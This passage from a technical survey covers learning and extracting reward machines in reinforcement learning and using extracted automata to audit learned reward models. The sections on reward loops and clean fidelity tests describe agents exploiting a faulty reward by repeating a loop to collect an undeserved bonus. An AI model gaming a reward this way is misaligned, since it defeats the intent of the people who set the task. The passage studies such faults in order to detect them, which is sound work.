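- Σ_i O_{m,n,i,j} = Σ_{j′} O_{m,n+1,j,j′}, so each step begins in the state where the previous one ended.
- Σ_j I_{s,a,s′,i,j} ≤ 1, so a raw step always leads from a given machine state to the same next state.
- Σ_r I_{s,a,r,s′,i,j} ≤ 1, so a raw step between two given machine states always earns the same reward.

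Among the solutions, the program picks one with the fewest raw steps that change the machine's state, counted as the sum of I_{s,a,s′,i,j} over all raw steps and all i ≠ j. The search starts with two machine states and adds another whenever the constraints have no solution.

For the corridor, two states and one such trigger are enough, but there are four possible triggers. The steps from start to key, key to corner, corner to key and key to start would each work, because they all occur in the rewarded trajectory and not in the other. A third trajectory, which visits the key but not the corner and earns 1, rules out the two triggers that involve the corner. No further trajectory can separate the remaining two, because one machine changes state when the agent enters the key cell and the other when it leaves, and in this corridor they always give the same rewards.

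Hyde and Santos collect the trajectories with a learning agent that chooses its actions using the current machine. Whenever a trajectory conflicts with that machine, the algorithm adds it to the data and solves the program again. Early machines were often wrong, but they made the agent behave so poorly that its trajectories soon contradicted them.

### Results in Officeworld and Breakfastworld

The first tests used Officeworld, a grid of rooms in which an agent delivers coffee, mail or both to an office, or visits rooms A, B, C and D in order. The agent saw only its position and the rewards. In results averaged over ten runs, it learned to perform optimally on every task.

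| Task | States in the true machine | States found | Trajectories in the program | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Deliver mail | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Deliver both | 4 | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 seconds |
| Patrol four rooms | 4 | 4 | 44 | 12,000 seconds |

The true machine for delivering both coffee and mail needs four states because the agent can fetch them in either order. Hyde and Santos explain that the agent sometimes settled on one order and never needed a state for the other. The learned machines averaged 3.2 states, so this probably happened in about eight of the ten runs. The agent's behaviour was still optimal, so a high score does not show that the machine matches the task.

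A machine with the right number of states can still have its triggers on the wrong cells. Both corridor machines have two states, and so did the machine that wrongly depended on the corner. The published results compare state counts and agent scores, so they don't show whether the triggers fall on the right cells.

The coffee task requires memory, but the shortest route to the office passes over the coffee. An agent that takes this route never sees a conflict, so a machine without memory seems sufficient. Hyde and Santos therefore had to make the agent act at random 20% of the time until the first conflict appeared.

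A second environment, Breakfastworld, tested whether rewards along the way help. The agent cooks, eats and leaves. Cooking gives a reward of −0.1 the first time and −0.3 the second, while eating gives 2 after cooking twice and 1 after cooking once. On leaving, the agent receives the total for the path it took. In a comparison version, all rewards before leaving are 0. The method found the correct number of states in both versions, but the solver took about 4 seconds with all the rewards and 1,103 seconds with only the reward for leaving. On a harder task that also involves washing up, it took 154 seconds with all the rewards and found no stable solution within 100,000 seconds with only the reward for leaving.

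The two penalties for cooking conflict exactly where the memory changes, so the solver can place a trigger there. With a single reward at the end, the trigger could be almost anywhere earlier in the episode. The return labels of Early and colleagues resemble this delayed version, so the integer program would probably perform poorly on them. A trained reward model could supply the missing step rewards, but they would have to be rounded first, because the program treats any difference as a conflict.

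The method also requires discrete states and actions. In the original Key task the agent's position is continuous, so the exact same step almost never occurs twice. The data would contain no conflicts, so a machine without memory would fit them perfectly. Dividing the square into cells would create conflicts, but some would be false, because some cells straddle the edge of a zone. Hyde and Santos propose extracting automata from recurrent networks to handle continuous environments, and cite the L* method of Weiss and colleagues.

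Large machines are another obstacle, because each recorded step adds one variable for every pair of machine states. To save time, Hyde and Santos don't let the machine return to a state it has left, which roughly halves this number. Even so, one 100-step trajectory would need about 133,000 variables for a 51-state machine like the Timer task's. The restriction also unrolls loops, so the Moving task's 80-state cycle would become a chain of about 100 states over a 100-step episode.

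### Learning with probabilities

Another way to build in finite states is to let the machine be in several states at once, with a probability for each, and to push those probabilities towards 0 and 1 during training. Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, do this for language recognition. Their model multiplies one matrix per symbol, like a weighted automaton, but each row of a matrix holds the probabilities of moving from one state to each of the others. The rows come from adjustable scores θ:

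T = softmax(θ / τ)

The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and lowering its temperature τ gives the largest score a greater share. At τ = 1, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.1, the first probability exceeds 0.9999. Training starts at τ = 1 and lowers it gradually. After training, the largest entry in each row determines the next state, and minimization removes redundant states. Umili and Capobianco argue that the automaton cannot misrepresent the trained model because the two are the same thing.

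They compared this with training recurrent networks, choosing the best one, and extracting a DFA from it with the method of Weiss and colleagues. For random target languages, the table gives the average accuracy and number of states over the best five of ten runs:

| States and symbols in the target | Learned directly | Extracted with L* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 states, 2 symbols | 100%, 8 states | 99.9%, 16 states |
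| 10 states, 3 symbols | 100%, 11 states | 97.4%, 296 states |
| 20 states, 3 symbols | 99.9%, 19 states | 69.5%, 390 states |
| 30 states, 2 symbols | 100%, 23 states | 99.9%, 77 states |
| 30 states, 3 symbols | 100%, 28 states | 61.7%, 373 states |

Direct learning is clearly better for finding the language. But the accuracy figures measure how well each machine matches the task, not how faithfully the extracted machine copies the network, so the table doesn't show whether the extracted machine's 62% accuracy is due to errors in the network or in the extraction.

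Umili and Capobianco's direct learning method still recovered all seven Tomita grammars exactly when they flipped 1% of the training labels. An exact solver, which looks for the smallest DFA that fits every label, ran out of memory on five of the seven. Human judgments contain mistakes, so a method that must fit every label would be a poor choice for learning from them.

### Learning the symbols as well

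*DeepDFA* still receives strings of ready-made symbols. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, consider the opposite case, in which the machine is known and a neural network has to learn which observations count as which symbol. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn both at once. At each step a network sg, the grounder, turns the raw state s into a probability p_j for each symbol j. These probabilities update the vector q of machine-state probabilities, which then gives the probability of each reward value:

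p = softmax(sg(s) / τ)

q_new = Σ_j p_j (q · T_j)

r = q_new · R

Here T_j is the transition matrix for symbol j and R holds each state's reward probabilities, so this is a probabilistic Moore machine.

The Key task's machine, with states N, K and P, illustrates how the symbols can be learned from rewards. Suppose the machine is certainly in N and the agent reaches a point that the grounder labels k with probability 0.8 and o with probability 0.2. The machine is then in K with probability 0.8 and in N with probability 0.2. If the next step is certainly t, the machine moves to P, and so predicts a reward of 1, with probability 0.8. If the agent does receive 1, training adjusts the scores to make that reward more likely. It can do this by raising the probability that the grounder gives to k at the earlier point. When the transitions are also adjustable, training can instead change where o leads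 from N, which would fit this reward equally well but describe the task wrongly.

Dewidar and Umili tested the method on eight navigation tasks. In four of them, the agent must visit certain items, sometimes in a fixed order. The other four add items that it must never touch. Depending on the version of the environment, the agent observes either its position or a 64 × 64 colour image. The algorithm trains the machine on recorded episodes at regular intervals, and the agent receives the machine-state probabilities along with its observation. Over five runs per task, these agents generally earned more reward than agents with an LSTM. The advantage was largest on the tasks with forbidden items, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the immediate penalty for touching one.

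These results show that the learned memory helps the agent, but they give little evidence that the learned machine is correct, because the study reports reward curves and doesn't compare the learned automata with the true ones. The model was also given the true number of symbols, five, which Dewidar and Umili acknowledge is unrealistic. Using 5 or 30 machine states made little difference.

Their temperature of 0.5 also does not guarantee definite transitions. If a state that should loop back to itself does so with probability 0.93, the chance of still being there after 20 steps is about 23%. The agent then receives drifting numbers, much like the hidden state of an ordinary network, and reading off the largest entries could give a machine that behaves differently from the trained model.

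Learning symbols from rewards is hardest when rewards are few. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) describes this as a known problem of neural reward machines and aims to reduce it by learning the symbols across many tasks. Krug and Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) also avoids a separate labelling function, but does so by putting formulas over the raw observations on the machine's arrows. In the Key task, the arrow from N to K could carry the condition 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ y ≤ 0.3, which is easier to check than a grounder's probabilities.

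### The argument against training a network first

In *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior*, Christoffersen, Li and colleagues (2023) object to training a recurrent network and then quantizing its hidden state, as Koul and colleagues do. They argue that the resulting transitions are not a direct function of the history of states and actions. A reader can follow a machine over states and actions from the history alone, but the arrows in a machine from a QBN are labeled with codes that the network computes, so the reader also needs the network. They also say that recurrent networks need a lot of data and are hard to tune.

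AutRL alternates between gathering experience, learning a DFA that predicts whether a history earns 1 or 0, and training an agent that sees the DFA's state along with its own position. The DFA learner penalises large automata, so a few odd outcomes do not enlarge the machine. On four small tasks, AutRL's agents needed less experience than LSTM agents to reach high rewards, roughly a tenth as much in the best case. One of these tasks withheld the reward from 10% of successful attempts and gave 10% of actions a random outcome.

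The objection is strong when a QBN supplies the symbols but weaker against L*, which uses an alphabet that people choose beforehand. The tasks are also tiny (the largest is a 5 × 5 grid), and Christoffersen and colleagues list continuous and high-dimensional states as an open challenge. On Atari games, which have such states, Koul and colleagues failed to train discrete memory from scratch but could insert it into recurrent policies that already worked.

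Extraction is also useful for examining a model that is already in use. Suppose a company trains agents on a reward model that drifts as the Key network did. Learning a machine directly from the same return labels might well produce the correct two-state machine, but it would not reveal the drift because it would not describe the network. Someone who can still choose the reward model might do better to learn a machine and use it as the reward, but examining a model that will stay in use requires extracting the machine from that model.

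### Several machines for the same data

A learned DFA can help an agent learn the best behaviour without matching the task. In the Hallway task, the agent must reach the right end of a row of ten cells and then the left end. One DFA that AutRL learned tracks exactly that. Another moves to its final state when the agent, on its way back, reaches the fourth cell from the left. Both contain enough memory for the agent to learn the best behaviour, but if the second DFA defined the reward, the agent could collect it at the fourth cell and never reach the left end.

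*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, by Shehab and colleagues, studies how much an expert's behaviour can reveal about a reward machine. The observer is assumed to know how the environment works and how likely the expert is to take each action after every sequence of environment states, but sees no rewards, symbols or machine states. If two histories end in the same environment state but the expert's action probabilities differ, the histories must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. A solver then searches for labelling and transition functions that separate every such pair.

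Only histories up to a limited length are needed to test a candidate machine. Let |S| be the number of environment states and u the maximum number of machine states. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, they and the environment can be in at most |S| · u² combinations of states. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repeats does not change where either machine ends. So if any pair of histories refutes the candidate, a pair with histories no longer than |S| · u² also does. For a 16-cell grid and four machine states, this limit is 256 steps.

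Their experiments needed much shorter histories. In a warehouse task, the agent goes back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of up to three steps, more than 150,000 candidate machines fitted the data. With nine steps, 12 were left, and they differed only in the names of their states and symbols. In a patrol task, the number fell from 1,152 candidates at six steps to 36 at nine. These 36 come from combining the six ways to rename the machine states with the six ways to rename the symbols.

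The work required grows quickly with the length of the histories, so Shehab and colleagues also developed a method that selects pairs of histories to examine. It looks for pairs on which about half of the candidates give one answer and the rest give another, so that learning the correct answer eliminates about half of them. On the warehouse task, this method narrowed the candidates to the 12 correct solutions within 12 steps in every trial, while randomly chosen pairs had eliminated almost none after 20 steps.

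Renaming the symbols does not change how the machine works, but the reader has to interpret them. The solver groups the danger cells under one symbol without indicating that they are dangerous, so the reader has to look at the cells and decide what they have in common.

Some ambiguities remain however much data there is. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies the easier setting in which the symbols are known. In one example, a robot must stack blocks in configuration a and then b, without passing through d. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its rewards, so it acts at random, and its behaviour alone can't distinguish success from permanent failure. More than 1,000 machines with up to four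 states fitted the data, and the smallest had three states, one fewer than the true machine.

Observed rewards would immediately distinguish these two outcomes, since only one of them keeps giving reward. A trained reward model therefore has an advantage as a source of data, because it gives a reward for any sequence. Once the alphabet and the rounding are fixed, only one smallest machine can match all those rewards. But that machine describes the structure of the model's reward, and different models can fit the same human labels.

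Assumptions also narrow the choice of machine. Shehab and colleagues can require that repeating a symbol has no effect after its first occurrence, which suits tasks made of separate stages. This would exclude the correct machine for the Charger or Timer task, because every further charging step or tick of the clock changes the machine's state. Preferring the smallest machine is also an assumption, as the three-state machine for the stacking task shows.

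Machines that are equivalent in one environment may differ in another. In the corridor example, one machine changes state when the agent enters the key cell, and the other changes when the agent leaves it for the start cell. Both give the same rewards on every possible trajectory. If someone opened a passage from the key cell straight to the middle cell, an agent could fetch the key and reach the treasure without stepping back to the start. The first machine would reward the agent and the second would not. Which machine captures the true structure of the task depends on what people meant by "having the key", and the original trajectories contain no evidence about that.

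## Checking a learned reward with an extracted machine

Once someone has extracted a machine from a reward model and written the intended rule as another machine, a program can compare the two on every sequence of symbols, however long. Unlike hand-made probes, this comparison doesn't depend on somebody thinking of the right trajectory. But the extracted machine may misdescribe the network, so an audit has to go back to the network before it reports a fault:

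1. Fix the alphabet, the labelling function and the largest difference in reward that still counts as agreement.
2. Extract a machine from the reward model.
3. Measure its fidelity on fresh sequences, which played no part in the extraction. If fidelity is too low, extract again with a finer alphabet or resolution.
4. Run the machine in parallel with the intended one, so that both read the same symbols.
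5. Find the shortest sequence on which their rewards differ.
6. Replay this sequence in the network as a raw trajectory.
7. Show the trajectory and its rewards to a person.

If the network's reward on the replayed sequence matches the extracted machine's, the reward model breaks the written rule. If it matches the intended machine's instead, the extraction is wrong, and the sequence becomes a counterexample for another round of extraction. A person still has to judge the written rule, because its author may have forgotten a case that the human labels covered. In that case, the network is right and the rule needs correcting.

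### An audit of a constructed Key model

Suppose extraction from a Key model produces a Mealy machine with three states: N (no key), F (key just collected) and K (key already used at the treasure). The machine gives 2.5 on the first treasure step after each key visit and 1 on later ones. A program can run it in parallel with the intended two-state machine by tracking the pair of their current states. Each cell below gives the intended reward, then the extracted machine's reward, then the next pair.

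| Intended / extracted state | on k | on t | on o |
|---|---|---|---|
| N / N | 0 and 0, to K / F | 0 and 0, stay | 0 and 0, stay |
| K / F | 0 and 0, stay | 1 and 2.5, to K / K | 0 and 0, stay |
| K / K | 0 and 0, to K / F | 1 and 1, stay | 0 and 0, stay |

The program explores the pairs breadth first. From N / N, both machines give a reward of 0 for all three symbols, and only k leads to a new pair. From K / F, the intended rule gives 1 for t and the extracted machine gives 2.5, so the shortest sequence on which they disagree is k t.

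This search always ends, because two machines with m and n states form at most m × n pairs of states. The shortest sequence on which they disagree never visits the same pair twice, since cutting out the loop between the two visits would give a shorter one. So if the machines disagree at all, they disagree on some sequence of at most mn symbols. A proof in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* cuts loops out of a joint path in the same way. Two 51-state machines for the Timer task form only 2,601 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

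The auditor should replay a realistic episode, because k t itself describes an impossible movement and replaying it would prove little. In a realistic episode, the agent starts where episodes normally start, walks into the key zone, and takes at least three steps between the zones before entering the treasure. The extracted machine still predicts 2.5 on arrival, because the symbol o changes neither N nor F. Since t covers a whole zone, the auditor should also try several points of entry. If the network gives about 2.5 for all of them, the fault is in the reward model.

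In this replay, an agent fetches the key, walks to the treasure and earns a bonus for arriving. Whether the bonus is only a small inaccuracy depends on how often an agent can collect it.

### Reward loops

A reward loop is a sequence of steps in which the agent collects some reward and both it and the machine return to where they started. The agent can repeat the loop until the episode ends, so the relevant quantity is the average reward per step.

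If the key and treasure zones touched, an agent could alternate between k and t. Under the extracted machine it would earn 0 and 2.5 in turn, an average of 1.25 per step, while staying in the treasure zone would earn 1. An agent trained on this reward would learn to alternate. Under the intended rule, alternating earns only 0.5 per step, half of what the agent would earn by staying in the treasure zone.

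With d empty steps between the zones, one round consists of a key step, d empty steps, a treasure step and d empty steps back, which gives a reward of 2.5 over 2 + 2d steps. The last column shows how large the first treasure reward would have to be for the loop to be as rewarding as staying.

| Empty steps between the zones | Reward per step in the loop | Reward per step for staying | First treasure reward needed to break even |
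|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 (the Key task) | 0.31 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 22 |

With ten empty steps in between, the loop earns 2.5 over 22 steps. Each extra step at the treasure adds a reward of 1, so staying there longer in each round brings the average closer to 1 but never above it. In the Key task as Early and colleagues built it, the best behaviour under the faulty reward is therefore still to fetch the key once and stay at the treasure. The fault only makes the return 1.5 too high here, but the same model would be dangerous in an environment where the zones touch.

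An audit therefore needs the environment's layout as well as the two machines. If we ignore the noise in the Key task, an agent that moves in steps of 0.1 can be at one of 121 points, which makes 363 situations when combined with the three pairs of machine states. A program can work backwards from step 100 and choose the best of the five actions under the learned reward in each situation at each step, which takes about 180,000 calculations. It can then score the resulting behaviour with the intended rewards. The difference between that score and the best possible one measures the harm the flaw does in this layout, and for the 2.5 bonus it is zero.

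Carr and colleagues check extracted policies against much larger layouts. Their largest example had 160,000 environment states, and its extracted machine had nine memory states. The agent had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In about 8,200 seconds, the method found a policy that does so with probability 0.98.

When a policy fails its requirement, the analysis also identifies critical pairs of memory state and environment state. Carr and colleagues retrain the network if the machine's choices in those pairs are close to random, and allow more memory if the choices are definite but wrong. An auditor of a reward model could use the same pairs to choose trajectories, and replaying them would show directly whether the network or the extraction is at fault.

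### Differences that do no harm

Some differences between a learned reward and the intended one cannot change which behaviour is best, and an audit that reported them all would make the real faults harder to find.

The simplest difference is a constant added to the reward at every step, which preference labels cannot rule out. The search would then return the single symbol o as its shortest disagreement. If every episode has the same length, the constant changes all returns equally, so the auditor can subtract it before searching. If the agent can end an episode early, the constant matters, because a positive one gives the agent a reason to delay. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also harmless, and the auditor can rescale the rewards before searching.

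Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Let x_t be the full situation at step t, meaning the agent's position and the states of both machines. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation, and suppose that the learned reward is

R′_t = R_t + Φ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t)

where R_t is the intended reward. Over an episode of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

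G′ = G + Φ(x_T) − Φ(x_0)

Individual rewards can differ greatly from the intended ones, but the return shifts only by an amount that depends on the first and last situations.

For example, change the extracted Key machine so that it gives −1.5 instead of 0 when the agent returns from state K to the key zone. The new machine looks worse, because it now contains two wrong numbers. But over repeated trips between the zones, with one treasure step per trip, the returns are:

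| Trips | Intended | First treasure step pays 2.5 | The same, with −1.5 for returning to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 11.5 |

The excess grows by 1.5 with every trip in the second-to-last column, but stays at 1.5 in the last column however many trips the agent makes.

A program can recognise shaping from the table of pairs. It gives the starting pair a potential of 0 and follows the arrows outwards. Each new pair's potential is the previous pair's potential plus the extracted reward minus the intended reward on the arrow between them. The program then checks that the difference in reward on each remaining arrow equals the change in potential along it. For both faulty machines, the potentials are 0 for N / N, 0 for K / F and 1.5 for K / K, so the arrow from K / K back to K / F should carry a difference of −1.5. It does in the machine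 with the penalty, so the difference there is pure shaping. In the original machine the difference on that arrow is 0, so the test fails.

Φ(x_T) depends on where the agent finishes, so shaping can affect how behaviours rank. In the Key task the best intended behaviour ends in K / K, where the potential is highest, so shaping can only help it. In other tasks shaping could favour a worse behaviour that ends in a state with higher potential, but by at most the gap between the largest and smallest potentials.

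Many agents also discount, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. The harmless addition is then γΦ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t), and its discounted sum again reduces to the terms for the first and last states. With discounting, the simpler difference Φ(x_{t+1}) − Φ(x_t) cancels only approximately.

The Embedding Space LSTM of Early and colleagues is a real case of this kind, with accurate returns but useless step rewards on the Timer task. It calculates each reward as the change in a running return, so each reward's error is the change in the running return's error, which has exactly the form of shaping. An agent that maximised the undiscounted total over full 100-step episodes might therefore do reasonably well. If the agent discounted rewards, or an episode stopped at step 60, the errors would not fully cancel. To tell whether such a model is usable, an auditor has to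 know how the agent will be trained.

### What a clean fidelity test proves

In step 3, the auditor draws fresh sequences and checks whether the machine and the network agree on each. Suppose that 1,000 sequences produce no disagreement. Let p be the true share of sequences on which the two disagree, within the distribution that the auditor samples from. The chance that n independent sequences all agree is

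(1 − p)^n

If p were 0.3%, this chance would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. A larger p would make a clean result less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. For n clean sequences, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 10,000 clean sequences, the limit is about 0.03%.

The sequences must be independent. The 100 steps of one trajectory are closely related, so ten trajectories don't count as 1,000 tests.

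Auditors who find a disagreement also tend to extract again and test the new machine on a new sample, and each test adds another chance that a wrong machine passes by luck. To keep the overall risk below δ, they can allow a risk of δ/2 on the first test, δ/4 on the second and so on, since these add up to less than δ. This is why L* needs more random samples for each successive equivalence query.

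An accurate network can still yield an extracted machine that often disagrees with it, so the fidelity test is needed even when the network performs well. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* trained five types of recurrent network on three Tomita grammars after flipping four training labels, then extracted DFAs using k-means with 20 clusters. All the networks were at least 99% accurate, and most of the DFAs agreed with their networks on at least 89% of test strings. However, the DFAs extracted from the multiplicative integration network agreed with it on only 69% of test strings for grammar 4 and 40% for grammar 7. These figures come from a single trial. Agreement improved as the number of clusters grew.

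The same study shows that tests on short strings can miss large differences in how networks handle long ones. All the networks had learned their grammars well on short strings. The researchers then took strings of length 200 that a network classified correctly and changed single symbols in ways that left the correct answer the same. The Elman network, a simple recurrent network, stayed correct under all these changes for only about 4% of the accepted strings of grammar 3, while the other four types of network did so for all of them.

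Training shifts an agent away from the sampled distribution and towards behaviour that gets a high reward, so if the reward model scores some unusual behaviour too highly, that behaviour becomes more common as training goes on. Suppose that a fault appears in one in 10,000 of the sampled trajectories and gets a higher reward than any trajectory without it. A test on 1,000 trajectories misses it about 90% of the time. An agent that only tried 10,000 random trajectories and kept the one with the highest reward would find the fault with a probability of about 63%. Reinforcement learning is more efficient than this random search, because after finding the fault once it tries similar actions more often. By the end, nearly every trajectory may contain the fault, even though the 0.3% bound still holds for the distribution that the auditor sampled.

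The remedy is to sample again from the agent as it trains. Each version of the agent produces a different distribution of trajectories, so the machine's fidelity needs to be tested on each one. Any disagreement between the machine and the reward model becomes a counterexample for the extraction. Situations that only a successful agent reaches, like the cleared first board that stopped the altered Breakout policy, would then appear in the tests.

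### Published checks of recurrent networks

Researchers have tested most of this procedure on networks that accept or reject strings. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) run L* on a network and check each hypothesis against the specification as soon as it appears. If the hypothesis accepts a word that the specification forbids, they run that word through the network. If the network also accepts it, they have found a real violation and stop. Otherwise, the word becomes a counterexample for L*. If the hypothesis meets the specification, they sample words to check whether the network accepts any that the hypothesis rejects. If they find none, they conclude that the network probably meets the specification.

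To test this method, they generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM on each until it was more than 95% accurate on its training words. For each DFA they wrote up to five specifications, 138 in all, by turning some rejecting states into accepting ones, so each specification was looser than the rule the network should have learned. They compared their method with plain random sampling and with extracting a complete DFA before checking it. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

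| Method | Violations found (138 checks) | Average time | Average length of the violating word | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting the machine first and checking it afterward did worst, probably because most extractions were still running when time ran out. The final machines averaged 319 states, compared with 26 when the researchers checked during extraction. This is a reason for an audit to compare early hypotheses with the intended rule instead of requiring a complete machine.

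Random sampling was slower but found 13 more violations, so it makes sense to use both methods. The violating words it found were also ten times as long, and a person can learn much more from a short one. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set the sample size for random sampling larger than necessary, at ln(2/γ)/(2ε²), where ε is the allowed error rate and γ the allowed risk. With both at 0.0005, that is about 16.6 million words. A sample of that size is meant for estimating an unknown rate to within ε in either direction. A test that stops at the first violation only has to rule out a rate above ε, and by the argument for clean samples, about 15,200 words are enough for that.

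The way words were sampled also mattered a great deal within the method. The researchers tried three ways of finding words on which the network and the hypothesis disagree, this time with a limit of 300 seconds. Sampling both accepted and rejected words from the hypothesis revealed 109 violations, and sampling words uniformly at random revealed 94. A search that favoured words for which the network's output was close to the threshold of 0.5 revealed only 30. This last result suggests that checks of a reward model should not be limited to outputs near the threshold, since a network can give an undeserved reward with complete confidence.

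The most useful result for reward models is that most of the violations found could be turned into many more by repeating a loop. One network wrongly accepted the word abcee, and in the hypothesis the letters abce formed a loop. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final e, and the network accepted every one of these words. They then automated the search. For each violating word, they followed the hypothesis and the specification in parallel, looked for loops, and tried each loop with 1 to 100 repetitions. If more than 20 of the resulting words were violations, they counted a "faulty flow". They found one for 81 of the 109 violations. In a reward model, a faulty flow could let an agent collect an undeserved reward again and again, so an audit should test every disagreement for loops in this way and then check the layout.

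*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the 2020 version of the study, also applied the method to records of who met whom in hospitals, schools, workplaces and households. The researchers trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, which are lists of people along which an infection could pass because each meeting happened later than the one before. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but all seven violated a specification that only required consecutive people in a sequence to have met at some time. Checking during extraction took 0.41 seconds on average and needed a hypothesis with two states, and every violating word it found had length 2. Random sampling took 0.48 seconds and found words with an average length of about 13, though a single word of length 71 accounts for most of that average.

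A sequence of two people is easy to understand because it shows a pair whom the network wrongly treats as having met. But the valid training sequences had 5 to 15 people, so a two-person sequence lies outside what the network learned from. The shortest disagreement can be the least relevant one, as the sequence k t was in the Key example. An auditor should therefore look for the shortest disagreement among the sequences the environment allows.

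All these checks look for words that the network accepts but should reject. In a reward model, these are the words that earn undeserved rewards. To find rewards that the model wrongly withholds, the auditor has to run the check again with the roles reversed. Khmelnitsky and colleagues expect the extension to Moore and Mealy machines to be straightforward but leave it to future work.

In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn a machine for only the violations, instead of one for the whole network. A violation is a word that the network accepts and the specification forbids. If the learned machine accepts nothing, there is a proven limit on the probability that the network breaks the specification. If it accepts any word, the network certainly breaks the specification, and the machine shows how.

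For the constructed Key model, the check would be whether the network's last reward on each word differs from the intended one by more than some tolerance. It does exactly when the last symbol is the first t after a key visit. The Mealy machine for this check has two states, "bonus waiting" and "no bonus waiting". It is smaller than the machine for the whole reward because it doesn't distinguish an agent that has never had the key from one that has already used it. For a Timer model with a single fault, the reduction in size could be much greater, provided that the fault doesn't depend on the clock.

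This approach needs only the network's outputs, so it would also work for transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead rewrites a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, which it then approximates by a weighted automaton. A transformer's attention computes a weighted average over all earlier positions, and a recurrent network can compute the same average by reading the positions in order and keeping a running average and total weight. Someone auditing a reward model this way would get weights instead of named states, and would still have to work out what the weights mean.

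Often nobody can write down the whole intended rule, but people can usually state some property it should have. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested one such property, robustness. They trained LSTMs on a simple communication protocol and on the behaviour of an online shop, adding a dummy symbol that should never change the answer. They then checked whether inserting up to five dummies into a word could change the network's answer. The networks passed. Checking during extraction took 10 to 20 seconds for most words, whatever their length, while the time for random sampling grew with word length.

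In the Key task, o serves as the dummy. Inserting empty steps anywhere in a trajectory should not change the rewards for the other steps, and an auditor can test this without knowing what the treasure is worth. Checking the property "no reward before the key" would have caught the drift in Early and colleagues' network. Such properties have to come from someone who understands the task. In the Timer task, for example, every empty step advances the clock, so a model that ignored the inserted steps would be wrong.
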